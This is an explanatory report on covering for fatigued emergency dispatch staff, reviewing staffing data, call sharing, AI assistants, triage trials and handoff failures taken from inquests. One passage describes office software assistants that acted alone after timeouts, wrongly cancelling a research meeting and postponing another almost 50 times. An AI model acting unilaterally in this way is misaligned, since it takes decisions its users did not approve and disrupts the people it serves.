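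Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or 56 hours each for six people. If all ten posts were filled, each person would work about 34 hours. On a one-person shift, nobody else is in the room to take over from a tired specialist, and calling in a colleague on a day off would probably make that colleague more tired for the next shift.

Hartford is a small centre, but shortages are common. EMS1 (2025) reports that 74% of American centres surveyed had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier, and that 22% of new trainees failed. Burnout had replaced recruitment as the main workforce problem. According to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), the survey was a joint project with Carbyne, which sells emergency communications systems and so has an interest in showing that centres need new technology.

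The higher average vacancy rate of around 25% in Fortune's *Why is America's 911 system still running on decades-old infrastructure* (2025) is out of date. It matches the average in IAED's *Results of a Nationwide 911 Staffing Survey* (2023), which covered 2019 to 2022. Rates also varied widely between centres. *Survey* (2023), a summary of the same results, reports that 105 of the 774 centres had at least half of their posts empty in 2022.

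Overtime fills many staffing gaps. Route Fifty describes dispatchers working 12 to 16 hours a day, and a cycle in which short staffing leads to overtime and stress, which cause more people to call out. A fatigue rule could easily worsen this cycle if the centre covered every suspension with someone else's overtime.

Some centres bring in outside staff instead. Franklin County, Pennsylvania, hired four dispatchers from an outside company to work up to 50 hours a week under a $163,000 contract, according to Carey (2026), in *911 staffing crunch prompts Pa. county to hire outside dispatchers*. This adds people without taking them from the existing team, but they work planned shifts, so a centre can't hire one on the spot when a call-taker fails a reaction test during the night.

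Emergency services outside the US are under pressure too. In evidence to UK Parliament (2026), John Martin said that 999 demand in south-west England had risen by 25% in ten years, while the population had grown by 8%. Unless staffing has kept up with demand, services there have less spare capacity than they used to.

### Another centre

Sharing calls with another centre is the most efficient way to cover for one missing person. Suppose two centres each have ten call-takers and enough calls to keep eight of them busy on average. If they answered calls from a single queue, the average wait would be about 8 seconds with all 20 on duty and 15 seconds with 19. If one centre had to manage alone with nine, its average wait would be 78 seconds. A rush at one centre often coincides with a lull at the other, so they need less spare capacity between them. Sharing works less well if a storm or a holiday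 makes both busy at once, or if call-takers need longer to handle calls from an unfamiliar area.

Until recently, England had a national system for passing 999 calls between ambulance services. The Intelligent Routing Platform started in November 2022 and sent calls to other services when the patient's own service was slow to answer, according to Healthcare Management's *NHSE to scrap 999 calls rerouting system*. NHS England's *Intelligent Routing Platform* (2024) required each service's phone system to share live data on its calls and available ambulances, put local callers first, and be able to transfer calls based on the patient's location.

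In April 2025, NHS England confirmed it wouldn't renew the contract. It told Healthcare Management that answer times had improved and that the patient's home service could better arrange alternatives to hospital. Patient Safety Learning (2025), summarising a news report, says the aim was to save money and that ambulance leaders were very concerned. Services can still help each other, as NHS England's specification for 2026/27 mentions calls transferred from other services when demand is high. It also requires each service to have some approach to regional or national call handling.

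Remote call-taking can work on a large scale. In January 2021, during the pandemic, HSJ's *LAS redirected more than 12,000 calls in last two weeks* reported that other services had answered all those calls for London, although its sources described such long-lasting support as incredibly unusual. Oakland's dispatch centre also rerouted calls in October 2026, after its dispatch software froze and its phone lines and internet connection failed (Police1, *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues*, 2026). Neither case involved a tired operator, but the same connections could be used to send a tired operator's calls elsewhere.

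The work a remote centre can take over depends on the information its staff can see. SECAmb's call-takers can triage a caller from another region. An electronic link usually passes the case to the right ambulance service, and if it fails, staff have to pass the details on manually. But the call-takers can't see the status of calls in that region, so they can't say when an ambulance will arrive. A remote centre is therefore a fairly good backup for a call-taker but a much worse one for a dispatcher, who needs to know where the crews are and which of them could divert to someone sicker.

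### A second clinician

A tired triage nurse or doctor needs a backup with clinical training. NHS England requires every ambulance service to run a clinical support hub day and night, with decision-support software and enough clinicians of the right seniority to reassess patients by phone. These clinicians could take over a tired colleague's patients, but the hub would fall behind on its own work.

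Backup clinicians could spend less time covering for a call-taker by checking only decisions not to send an ambulance. A call-taker in the busy example handles 24 calls an hour. If one in ten ends without an ambulance, and a clinician spends four minutes checking each of those, the checks take about ten minutes an hour, whereas replacing the call-taker would take the full hour.

Clinicians on non-emergency lines may have no more time to spare than anyone else. NWJCC's *Director of Commissioning for Ambulance Services and National Programmes Report* (2026), written for the body that commissions ambulance services in Wales, attributes NHS 111 Wales's performance problems mainly to a mismatch between capacity and demand. A line with too few staff for its own callers can't take over much work from a tired nurse.

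### Who to ask first, and how long to wait

A centre with several possible backups needs to decide whom to ask first and how long to wait for them. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) studies this problem for software that shares decisions with people. It proposes a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that gives each decision-maker a time limit and can include steps to gain more time. In its notation, H(5)A means that a human has five minutes to decide, after which the software agent decides.

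To compare strategies, they take the expected quality of each possible decision, subtract the cost of the delay before it, and weight the result by the chance of getting a decision at that moment. In an invented dispatch example, a supervisor has a 60% chance of answering within 20 seconds, and takes 10 seconds on average when they do. The supervisor's decision is worth 0.95, where 1 is a perfect decision. If the supervisor hasn't answered after 20 seconds, an AI system makes a decision worth 0.80. If each second of delay costs 0.002, the strategy is worth:

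0.6 × (0.95 − 0.02) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.862

Using the AI at once is worth 0.80, so the centre should try the supervisor first. But if each second costs 0.01, perhaps because the patient may not be breathing, the strategy is worth:

0.6 × (0.95 − 0.10) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.75

In this case, the AI should decide immediately. The two options are equal when the penalty for each second of delay is about 0.0064, so a centre might want to use different strategies for a sprained ankle and a suspected cardiac arrest.

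With the lower delay penalty, the supervisor needs to answer within the limit only 24% of the time for asking them first to be the better strategy. But this comparison leaves out the tired call-taker, who is already on the line. If their own decision is worth 0.90 and adds no delay, it beats both alternatives, and the centre shouldn't suspend the call-taker during that call.

Scerri and colleagues developed the idea after simpler rules failed in their own office. They had given members of a research group software assistants that could, for example, tell colleagues that someone would be late for a meeting. At first, an assistant that asked its user for a decision would wait indefinitely for an answer, while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The researchers then let the assistants act alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes. After one such timeout, an assistant wrongly cancelled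 the group's weekly research meeting. Another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The replacement planned ahead, weighing the harm from waiting against the harm from a bad decision. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The researchers report that it consistently made sensible choices about when to act alone. That is encouraging, but in an office a bad decision wastes an hour of people's time, and users often took minutes or days to respond. Nobody has shown that a similar system works when delays are measured in seconds and mistakes can kill someone.

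Their mathematics does give dispatch centres some guidance. No single strategy is best everywhere, and a time limit doesn't always help. If each extra second of delay does the same harm, and the backup is equally likely to answer in any given second, then waiting is as worthwhile after a minute as it was at the start. A time limit helps when each extra second does more harm than the last, or when the backup becomes less likely to answer as time passes. Both seem likely in dispatch, since a patient may be getting worse and a supervisor who hasn't answered after 20 seconds is probably on another call.

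The office assistants could also postpone a meeting to give their users more time to reply. A dispatch centre could similarly send the nearest ambulance provisionally while waiting for a backup to answer, and divert or cancel it later. In one version of the researchers' model, extra time was most useful when the backup's chance of answering was neither very high nor very low. It was unnecessary if the backup was almost certain to answer soon, and wasted if the backup was very unlikely to answer.

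Users could also forbid their assistants from taking particular actions, and some banned them from moving meetings to lunchtime. A dispatch centre might likewise stop an AI from closing a call from a child, so only people could be backups for that call. The centre would then have to decide what happens if none of them answers. Leaving the tired call-taker in charge, with instructions to send an ambulance if in doubt, would probably be safer than leaving the child on hold.

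## What can an AI system take over, and what does it take over today?

AI systems answer non-emergency calls for many American dispatch centres, and a system in New Orleans screens some 911 calls about car crashes. These systems take a call because of the number dialled or because every call-taker is busy. No centre is known to hand calls to AI because an operator is tired. The AI tools tested in randomised trials in live dispatch centres only advise staff or rank waiting patients, and their effect on decisions was small or uncertain.

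### Six jobs with different amounts of authority

An AI system in a dispatch room could do at least six jobs, not all of which involve making decisions. They are listed here roughly in order of authority.

| Job | What the AI does | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Turns speech into text | The operator, who also hears the caller |
| Advising | Flags a possible cardiac arrest, for example | The operator, who can ignore the flag |
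| Asking questions | Interviews the caller and records the answers | Whoever reads the answers, if they notice what is missing |
| Ranking the queue | Suggests who should get the next ambulance | The dispatcher, who can choose someone else |
| Closing a case | Ends the call without sending anyone | Often nobody, unless the caller rings back |
| Dispatching | Sends a crew | The dispatcher, who can divert or cancel it |

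Dispatching is at the bottom because it commits an ambulance, but closing a case may be more dangerous because mistakes are harder to notice. SECAmb already lets software allocate crews to its most urgent calls, and a dispatcher checks the result.

In its guide for emergency centres, the US government's cybersecurity agency described AI as a decision-support tool that was gradually coming into use (CISA, 2025). According to Carey's *Survey* of 740 emergency communications professionals, 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI by December 2026. That figure includes centres that were still evaluating AI, so the share using it on live calls must be lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

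Some centres use AI without announcing it. Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years before the public found out, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

### Crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans has gone further than most centres by letting an AI system handle some 911 callers. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) describes the system, a Carbyne product that the city had used for about two years by August 2026. It can start only if all human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash already reported.

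The system then checks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or updates. Anyone reporting something else goes to a human. The agency that runs the centre says it has safeguards to make sure callers can reach a person, but it doesn't appear to have published any error rates.

The AI could mistake a second crash for the first. It could also recognise the crash correctly but miss that the caller has something new to report, such as that a driver who seemed fine has stopped breathing. The centre could estimate how often each error happens by having a person listen to a random sample of the calls that the AI ended.

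This trigger depends on the queue, but suspending a call-taker would still affect it. In the hypothetical 911 centre's busy spell, suspending one of the ten call-takers raises the share of time when everyone is occupied from about 41% to 65%. A system with New Orleans's rules would therefore become available much more often, even though it had no information about who was tired.

### Non-emergency lines

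Most commonly, an AI system answers the centre's non-emergency number. At Lake County 911 in Indiana, which has a critical staffing shortage, an AI call-taker named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months (CBS News, *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, 2026). Brown County, Wisconsin, started using an assistant of the same name, made by Aurelian, in October 2026. It takes only calls that used to go to the non-emergency phone menu. That menu is part of a line that received about 160,000 calls in 2025 (WTAQ, *Brown County Public Safety Communications Launches AVA Virtual Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls*, 2026).

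Other agencies are also introducing AI for non-emergency calls. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) describes a phased launch at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages. Ankeney's *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that an assistant called Ashley, based on technology from the police supplier Axon, will answer the police non-emergency line in Boulder, Colorado. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports that the Salt Lake Valley's centre planned to launch its own assistant on December 4, 2026. In all these places, the type of call determines whether AI answers, and people still answer 911 calls.

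The assistant's role depends on the request. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, it asks a caller with a parking ticket where the ticket was issued and routes the call, according to Gov1's *Wis. counties turn to AI to manage non-emergency police calls*. It can take the whole report for a complaint or a minor crime. Dispatchers in Akron, Ohio, review the information it gathers, according to *Ohio Police Department Lets AI Answer Non-Emergency Calls*.

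An AI call-taker usually returns a call to a human by transferring it automatically. According to CRESA's *Meet AVA*, if a caller in Clark County, Washington, describes an emergency, the call goes to a live call-taker along with the information already gathered. In *Aurelian Call Assistant*, Benton County Emergency Services promises an immediate transfer for any call that turns out to be urgent or complex. These transfers protect callers only if the AI recognises the emergency, which could be hard when someone sounds calm or has to speak in code because an attacker is in the room.

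Aurelian's assistant also closes cases, according to the company. In *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls*, Aurelian says that staff at a centre called MACC 911 review the calls that lead to a request for service, while its AI resolves the rest automatically. It says this cut the centre's non-emergency calls by about 75% and its total calls by about 50%. Closing cases seemed the most sensible power to take away from a tired call-taker first, and the AI already has it, although it uses it on calls that are much less likely to be emergencies.

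The published results don't show how safely it does this. Officials in Volusia County, Florida, said the assistant successfully resolved 98.5% of non-emergency reports, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*, which is based on information from Aurelian and the sheriff's office. But a call can count as resolved without having been handled correctly. Suppose that one in 500 of Lake County's 35,000 calls was really an emergency, and that the AI failed to recognise a tenth of those. Seven people would then have gone without the help they needed, and if the AI ended their calls normally, all seven calls could count as resolved.

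### How a non-emergency assistant could let a tired call-taker rest

An AI system can back up a tired 911 call-taker without taking their calls. It can take over other work across the centre, so that a colleague is free to relieve them.

In the hypothetical centre's busy spell, callers wait 25 seconds on average with all ten call-takers on duty. If an AI took over a quarter of the work, the load would fall from 8 to 6. The same formula then gives an average wait of about 8 seconds with nine call-takers and about 21 seconds with eight. The centre could send two people to rest and still answer slightly faster than it did with all ten and without the AI.

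Emergency callers would gain less than this if the centre already put them first. Before La Crosse County had its assistant, for example, dispatchers often left non-emergency callers on hold while they answered 911. The AI may also have few routine calls to take at 4 a.m., and the benefit disappears if the centre employs fewer people because of it. Brown County's director said its assistant wouldn't affect staffing levels.

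This still seems the best way to use today's AI against fatigue. Nobody has to judge whether the AI would handle an emergency better than a tired person, and a false fatigue alarm does little harm because the centre has spare staff.

### Alerts during emergency calls

An AI adviser leaves the tired operator in charge, so it helps only if the operator takes good advice and ignores bad advice. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019, before today's language models existed (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Their software analyzed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Whenever it detected a possible arrest, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

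Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with software alerts and 90.5% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They weren't noticeably faster with alerts either. The trial was designed to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers already recognised more than 90% of arrests without alerts. It therefore couldn't rule out a modest benefit. It also included only arrests that the software had detected, in which the words spoken on the call were probably clearest.

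Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the trial, its alerts came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. In 22 cases, a dispatcher failed to recognise a real arrest even with an alert about it on the screen.

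Dispatchers probably ignored alerts because they distrusted the tool. More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no reasons for its alerts.

Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if the centre had let the software send a full cardiac arrest response after every alert, it would have recognised 54 more arrests over the 16 months and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest, which many services would probably accept. However, dispatchers may have already sent an ambulance to some of the 54 patients for another reason. Software can send a crew fairly easily, but a patient in cardiac arrest also needs someone to start CPR before the ambulance arrives,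 and the caller still needs a person, or a much more capable AI, to explain what to do.

Later work on strokes has the same problem with false alarms. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on 2,980 calls to the emergency centre in Bergen, Norway, that combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital records and prescriptions. It detected 81.0% of the strokes and correctly ruled out 79.6% of the other cases. It also recognised nine of 14 strokes that the centre's operators had missed, which is promising, but 14 cases are far too few to rely on.

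Strokes made up 23% of the calls in that test, so about half of the system's alarms were correct. Strokes probably make up about 1% of the centre's real calls, and at that rate only about 4% of alarms would be correct unless the researchers raised the threshold, which they plan to study. All the test calls without a stroke came from 2022, while about half the stroke calls came from 2019, so the system might have learned differences between the years as well as the signs of stroke.

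Nobody has shown that alerts help tired dispatchers more than rested ones. They might if fatigue makes people miss clues that software would catch, but they might also make a tired person too willing to agree with the software. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe the situation first.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

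Dispatchers in a Swedish trial mostly followed the AI. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran at two dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. It covered cases where an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one. In about half of these cases, chosen at random, the dispatcher could see which patient the software rated as most at risk. The dispatcher made the final choice after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

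A choice counted as correct if the chosen patient turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst. Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time without the software and 68.3% with it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the software nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance.

The evidence for that gain is weak. The trial stopped at 1,245 of these situations instead of the planned 1,500 because a researcher had to finish a doctoral thesis. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63. Spangler and colleagues warn that even using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could make the result statistically insignificant.

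Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software chose 80.9% of the time. If they had always followed the software, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time. The software also showed whether it was confident, but dispatchers followed it about equally often either way. A simple form of learning to defer would use the software's choice when it was confident and the dispatchers' choice otherwise. This would have been correct 71.8% of the time, almost as often as always following the software, and would have left about half of the decisions to people.

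Dispatchers with the software also took a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance after starting the comparison, versus 202 seconds without it. This analysis was unplanned, so the result needs a further test. If it holds up, the time saved could matter as much as accuracy for a tired dispatcher with several patients waiting.

Ranking patients is a fairly safe job for a backup AI. Every patient in the trial was due to get an ambulance, so a mistake meant a longer wait rather than a refusal. This also limits what the trial can show about decisions not to send an ambulance.

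Most other systems haven't been tested in a trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and their results didn't show consistent improvement. In 11 of the studies, researchers developed a model and tested it on past data, but never on independent data from elsewhere. The review left out conference papers and preprints, where much of the research on language models appears.

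### Language models that triage patients

Only two of those 18 studies used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and neither had a model talk with real patients. One compared the priorities that a model and experts assigned to invented scenarios, and the other simulated conversations between callers and dispatchers.

Recent tests outside dispatch suggest that a language model's triage depends heavily on how a service uses it. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave models short intake notes and had them choose between an ambulance, an emergency department, an appointment and care at home. When asked directly, models over-triaged up to 44% of cases in the full set and up to 50% in one part of it. A service that replaced a tired, over-cautious nurse with one of these models could send even more people to hospital.

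Their own system, ALLMTS, constrains the model more. The model picks the relevant guideline from the commercial set that telephone nurses use, then works through its questions using the note, and the guideline determines the outcome. On the same part of the test set, ALLMTS cut over-triage to at most 2%, with little under-triage. All five researchers are affiliated with Vstorm, a Polish technology firm, so an independent test would be valuable.

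Conversations are much less tidy than brief notes, and the important fact may come last. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on written conversations between emergency department nurses and patients. The models had to rate urgency at five points as each conversation unfolded. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929, and the best model scored 0.295.

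The models did considerably better on completed records than on conversations. They seemed to rely too much on the patient's first complaint and make poor use of later information. That would be dangerous on a call that starts with a mild headache and progresses to slurred speech two minutes later. But a language model generated 425 of the 475 conversations, and none were dispatch calls, so the gap might be smaller or larger on real dispatch calls.

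These two studies suggest that a language model should check a tired operator's finished notes instead of taking over the conversation. The call-taker would still ask the questions, then run the notes through a system like ALLMTS before closing a case without sending help. A clinician would get involved if the system's conclusion differed from the call-taker's. This would catch some wrong conclusions, but not questions the call-taker forgot to ask.

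### Telemedicine, with and without a clinician's approval

A telemedicine service could let an AI question the patient and draft advice for a clinician to approve before the patient sees it, or it could let the AI advise the patient directly. Only the second arrangement transfers decision authority to the AI.

*A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested software on recordings of past calls to a Danish medical helpline. According to a later review, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, the software raised the share of strokes identified from 52.7% to 63.0%, and the share of suspected strokes that were real from 17.1% to 24.9%. But if the software had made the final decision, it would still have missed more than a third of the strokes, and some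 of those patients might have been told to stay at home.

A clinician who has to approve an AI's drafts should catch some unsafe advice, but how much depends on how alert the clinician is. Suppose the AI's draft is unsafe in 4% of consultations. An alert clinician who catches three-quarters of the unsafe drafts reduces that to 1%. A tired clinician who skims them and catches a quarter reduces it only to 3%. If the tired clinician would have given unsafe advice in 2% of consultations without the AI, then using the AI makes patients less safe, even though a clinician approves every draft.

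A service that brings in an AI because a clinician is tired therefore shouldn't ask the same clinician to approve the AI's work. It needs another clinician, who could cover several tired colleagues if approving a draft takes much less time than a full consultation. That clinician should also be able to ring the patient. SECAmb's rule that a clinician may not judge a disposition without having spoken to the patient would prohibit approval from a summary alone.

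The triage tests above also assessed urgency ratings, not advice. An AI could correctly tell a patient to see a GP the next day and still recommend the wrong painkiller in the meantime. A service would need to check both the ratings and the advice before letting an AI work without approval.

### Failures that affect every call at once

An AI system should be as accurate in the twelfth hour of a shift as in the first, and it can handle many calls at once. But copies of the same AI tend to make the same mistakes, while tired people's mistakes differ somewhat from person to person.

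The simplest shared failure is an outage. In the Copenhagen trial, the software processed only 74.7% of the centre's calls because of downtime. This did little harm because dispatchers without alerts worked as normal. If the software had been deciding calls, someone else would have had to decide about a quarter of them. A backup AI may also fail at the same time as the centre's other systems. NENA's 2025 survey found a surge in system outages at 911 centres and new threats from cyberattacks.

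Accents and noisy lines cause a different kind of failure, which overall accuracy can hide because the AI works for most callers. Suppose 5% of callers have a particular accent, and the AI is right about only 60% of them but all of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 98%, yet it fails two in five callers with that accent and will keep doing so until somebody checks. A human call-taker might struggle with the same accent, but could ask the caller to repeat something or pass the call to a colleague. Nobody seems to have published error rates for dispatch AI by accent or background noise, so a centre should measure them on its own calls before it lets an AI close any.

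Transcripts also leave out sounds that matter. In Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin*, a La Crosse County 911 official said that dispatchers pick up changes in inflection and background noises, and doubted that AI could do the same. Systems that analyse the audio directly may eventually prove the official wrong, but the Bergen system turns the call into text first.

Unusual emergencies are hard for people too, particularly tired ones, but an AI may also repeat the same mistake. If a new drug or a gas leak produces symptoms it hasn't learned to recognise, it may misjudge every caller, whereas ten call-takers in one room could hear each other and notice something odd. Even ordinary changes in callers can make an AI less accurate. Spangler and colleagues monitored their software for declining accuracy and retrained it once, when they thought they saw a decline.

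Relying on AI to free up staff makes an outage worse. In the example above, an assistant that takes a quarter of the calls allows the hypothetical centre to rest two of its ten call-takers. If the assistant fails during the busy spell, the remaining eight must take its calls too, and the queue keeps growing until someone returns from a break. The centre should therefore keep staff on breaks close enough to call back, and allow time for anyone who has been asleep to wake up properly.

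## What goes wrong when a case changes hands?

Two things in particular go wrong when a case changes hands: nobody takes charge of it, or the new person takes charge but believes something false about it. Investigators have found both after deaths, and an alert person could usually have made the same mistake. A handoff is therefore a risk in itself, and a centre should be fairly sure that fatigue is the bigger risk before it suspends a tired call-taker. Fatigue often isn't the bigger risk when a call is already in progress, and it's usually safer to let the call-taker finish with someone listening in.

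### When to hand over, and what to pass on

A call-taker is easiest to relieve between calls, because no caller has to wait and the details of earlier cases should already be in the record. The call-taker only needs to pass on unfinished tasks, such as a promised callback.

During a call, the newest information may exist only in the call-taker's memory. The caller may also be following instructions from a call-taker they have started to trust.

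Some crew is nearly always on its way to someone, so whenever the centre hands over to a new dispatcher, that person will usually have to take over live cases. The crews will keep acting on their last orders, so the new dispatcher has to know what those orders were.

Suppose a woman rings because her husband has chest pain, and an ambulance is already on the way. Whoever takes over needs to know six things:

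1. The location, including that the entrance is at the back.
2. What the caller said, in her own words where possible: "he's gone grey."
3. The instructions she has already had, such as to sit him down and unlock the door.
4. Which crew is going, and whether it has confirmed that it's going.
5. Any open doubts. She hasn't said whether he passed out, for example.
6. Who makes the decisions from now on.

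The last item is easy to leave out because it isn't about the patient. But according to research cited in *Improving the Accuracy of the Gynaecology Handover Process*, handover transfers authority and responsibility as well as information, and both people have to take an active part.

Even doctors often leave out several of these items. *End-of-shift surgical handover* reports on 208 patient handovers between surgical teams. Almost none began with how ill the patient was, and only 48.5% ended with a recommended plan. Nobody repeated the information back to check it.

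### The night shift at Dover

The clearest case of a tired person passing on a false belief comes from the coastguard, which does much the same work as an ambulance control room. In November 2021, an inflatable boat carrying at least 33 people sank in the English Channel. Two of them survived. The Cranston Inquiry (2026) reconstructed the night:

- 01:48: The search and rescue coordinator at Dover takes the first call from the boat and thinks it could be a real emergency.
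- 02:27: The coordinator broadcasts a call for help to all ships in the area. The closest, a French warship about 15 minutes away, doesn't respond.
- 03:24: A British Border Force ship, the *Valiant*, reaches the position in the broadcast and finds no sinking boat.
- 06:46: The *Valiant* ends its search. It has picked up people from three other boats.
- 12:57: The coastguard learns that a fishing vessel has found bodies.

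The last call from the boat probably ended at 03:17, and everyone on board was in the water by 03:33, according to LBC.

By the end of the night shift, the coordinator had decided that the second boat the *Valiant* found was the one that had called, although it didn't match the information from the calls. The coordinator didn't write this down or tell colleagues, and the records named the first boat instead. The day shift relied on the handover and the incorrect records, and formally closed the incident. The inquiry's survival expert thought some people were still alive at around 7 a.m. and a few until the early afternoon. The inquiry concluded that a proper search that day would have saved more lives.

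Fatigue may well have played a part. The coordinator was the only fully qualified person on the Dover search and rescue team that night, had two trainees to look after, and worked a 12-hour shift without a break. The coordinator told the inquiry they had felt overwhelmed and fatigued. By August 2021, the coastguard knew of "tiredness bordering on exhaustion" among staff at Dover. But the inquiry attributed the bad decisions to extreme pressure, poor supervision, the limits of remote support and a widespread belief that callers from small boats exaggerated. It's impossible to say how much a rested coordinator would have done differently in the same conditions.

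A more complete handover wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the night shift would still have passed on its false belief that the boat was safe. The day shift needed to ask why the night shift believed this. Asking "Which of the three boats was it, and how do we know?" might have exposed the problem at once, since the coordinator's answer differed from what was in the records.

Someone more senior was supposed to review the coordinator's decisions but didn't, partly because of short staffing. Staff elsewhere in the coastguard's network were helping Dover remotely, but they didn't have complete information about what was happening.

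The inquiry told the coastguard to make sure its measures for reducing the risks of remote working were effective, and to train staff not to assume that callers exaggerate. It also recommended technology for working out which reports are about the same boat. According to the UK Government's interim response, *Cranston Inquiry Report*, a coordinator supporting Dover from elsewhere now deals only with small boats during the shift, has a direct line to Dover, and can get the same calls, radio messages and aircraft video. These changes should help if a centre passes a tired operator's work to another site, although the response doesn't show how much they have reduced mistakes.

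### When nobody owns the case

A dispatcher can assign a case to a crew that hasn't accepted it. John Kennedy's wife rang South Australia's emergency line at 00:19 on 16 April 2020 because he had severe chest pain. *Inquest into the Death of John Douglas Kennedy* (Kereru, 2025) reports that an ambulance reached him at 00:43, and that he was in cardiac arrest by then or soon afterwards.

According to the AI-generated summary in Coronial's *Coroner's Finding*, the dispatcher lost that time by verbally assigning a crew six minutes away, then waiting more than eight minutes without confirmation. Meanwhile, a paramedic from that crew phoned to ask for a lower-priority hospital transfer instead, and the dispatcher agreed. The doctor who treated Kennedy thought a faster ambulance probably wouldn't have saved him. The mistake is still worth preventing, and a well-rested dispatcher could make it too.

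The software should time each order and, if the crew hasn't confirmed it within, say, 30 seconds, mark the case as unassigned and alert the dispatcher. A suspended operator's cases need the same rule, and the system should treat each case as still belonging to the operator until the backup accepts it.

Responsibility for a case can also fade gradually as more people become involved. *Inquest into the Death of Narisha Faye Cash* (Fitzgerald, 2025) describes how Nish Cash rang Victoria's emergency line during a mental health crisis at around 9:30 p.m. on 26 March 2020. A police call-taker questioned her, and a dispatcher tried to find a police unit. A sergeant then referred the call to the police station's watch house, where a constable phoned her and passed an update to a second dispatcher at about 10:05 p.m. When the first unit arrived at 11:10 p.m., she had already died.

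At least five people had handled the case by then, and none had asked for an ambulance. The police investigator thought units might have been available both when she first rang and at 10:05 p.m. Each person may have assumed that someone else was dealing with the whole problem, but that is a guess, and the findings, which are about the system, don't depend on it. The inquest examined how the services managed her calls and allocated police, not how tired anyone was. Fitzgerald made recommendations to the police, the ambulance service, the emergency call service and two government departments.

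Shift changes make it easier to drop a case, because a person about to leave can expect someone else to deal with it. Coronial summarises a New South Wales inquest into a case where two police officers were close to the address but went back to the station to finish their end-of-shift tasks. They didn't tell the next shift. The dispatcher didn't escalate the case after 30 minutes, and the wording of the dispatch messages made it seem less urgent than it was.

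### When two people both decide

A handoff can also leave two decision-makers in charge of the same case, and they may give conflicting orders. Suppose a tired dispatcher has just told a crew to continue to a man with chest pain. The backup, who thinks the handoff is complete, tells the same crew to divert to a child who isn't breathing. The crew has to choose between the orders or spend time asking which one to follow.

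This doesn't seem to have been the main problem in any of the cases above, which all involved too little authority rather than too much. But a system that suspends operators automatically could make clashes more common, particularly if operators don't know they have been suspended.

The way to prevent both problems is exclusive authority, which means that exactly one person or system can make a given decision at any moment. Zhang, Liu and Li (2026), in *TEAR*, built this into a system that switches control of a robot arm between a remote human and an AI. The arm's next action is:

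(1 − m) × human's command + m × AI's command

Here m is 0 when the human is in charge and 1 when the AI is. It can't be anything in between, so the arm never blends the two commands. If the human is in charge and the connection fails, the arm holds its last position until it receives a new command or control passes to the AI.

A similar rule would work for dispatch. The last accepted order would stand, and the old dispatcher would keep authority until the new one accepted the handoff. The software would then block further orders from the old dispatcher, who could still point out a mistake but couldn't redirect a crew.

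TEAR also guards against control bouncing back and forth. It produces a score for whether a switch is due, and changes who is in charge when that score reaches 0.40. The score must then fall below 0.30 before another switch is possible. Otherwise, a score that stayed high would trigger one switch after another. TEAR also sets a minimum gap between switches, about two-thirds of a second on the real robot.

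In ten simulated trials and ten trials on a real robot arm for each method, TEAR succeeded nearly as often as a human in full control, while using the human only 20% to 27% of the time. The arm moved oranges and toy ducks, so this is weak evidence about emergency calls. The trials do show that exclusive authority and limits on switching are easy enough to program.

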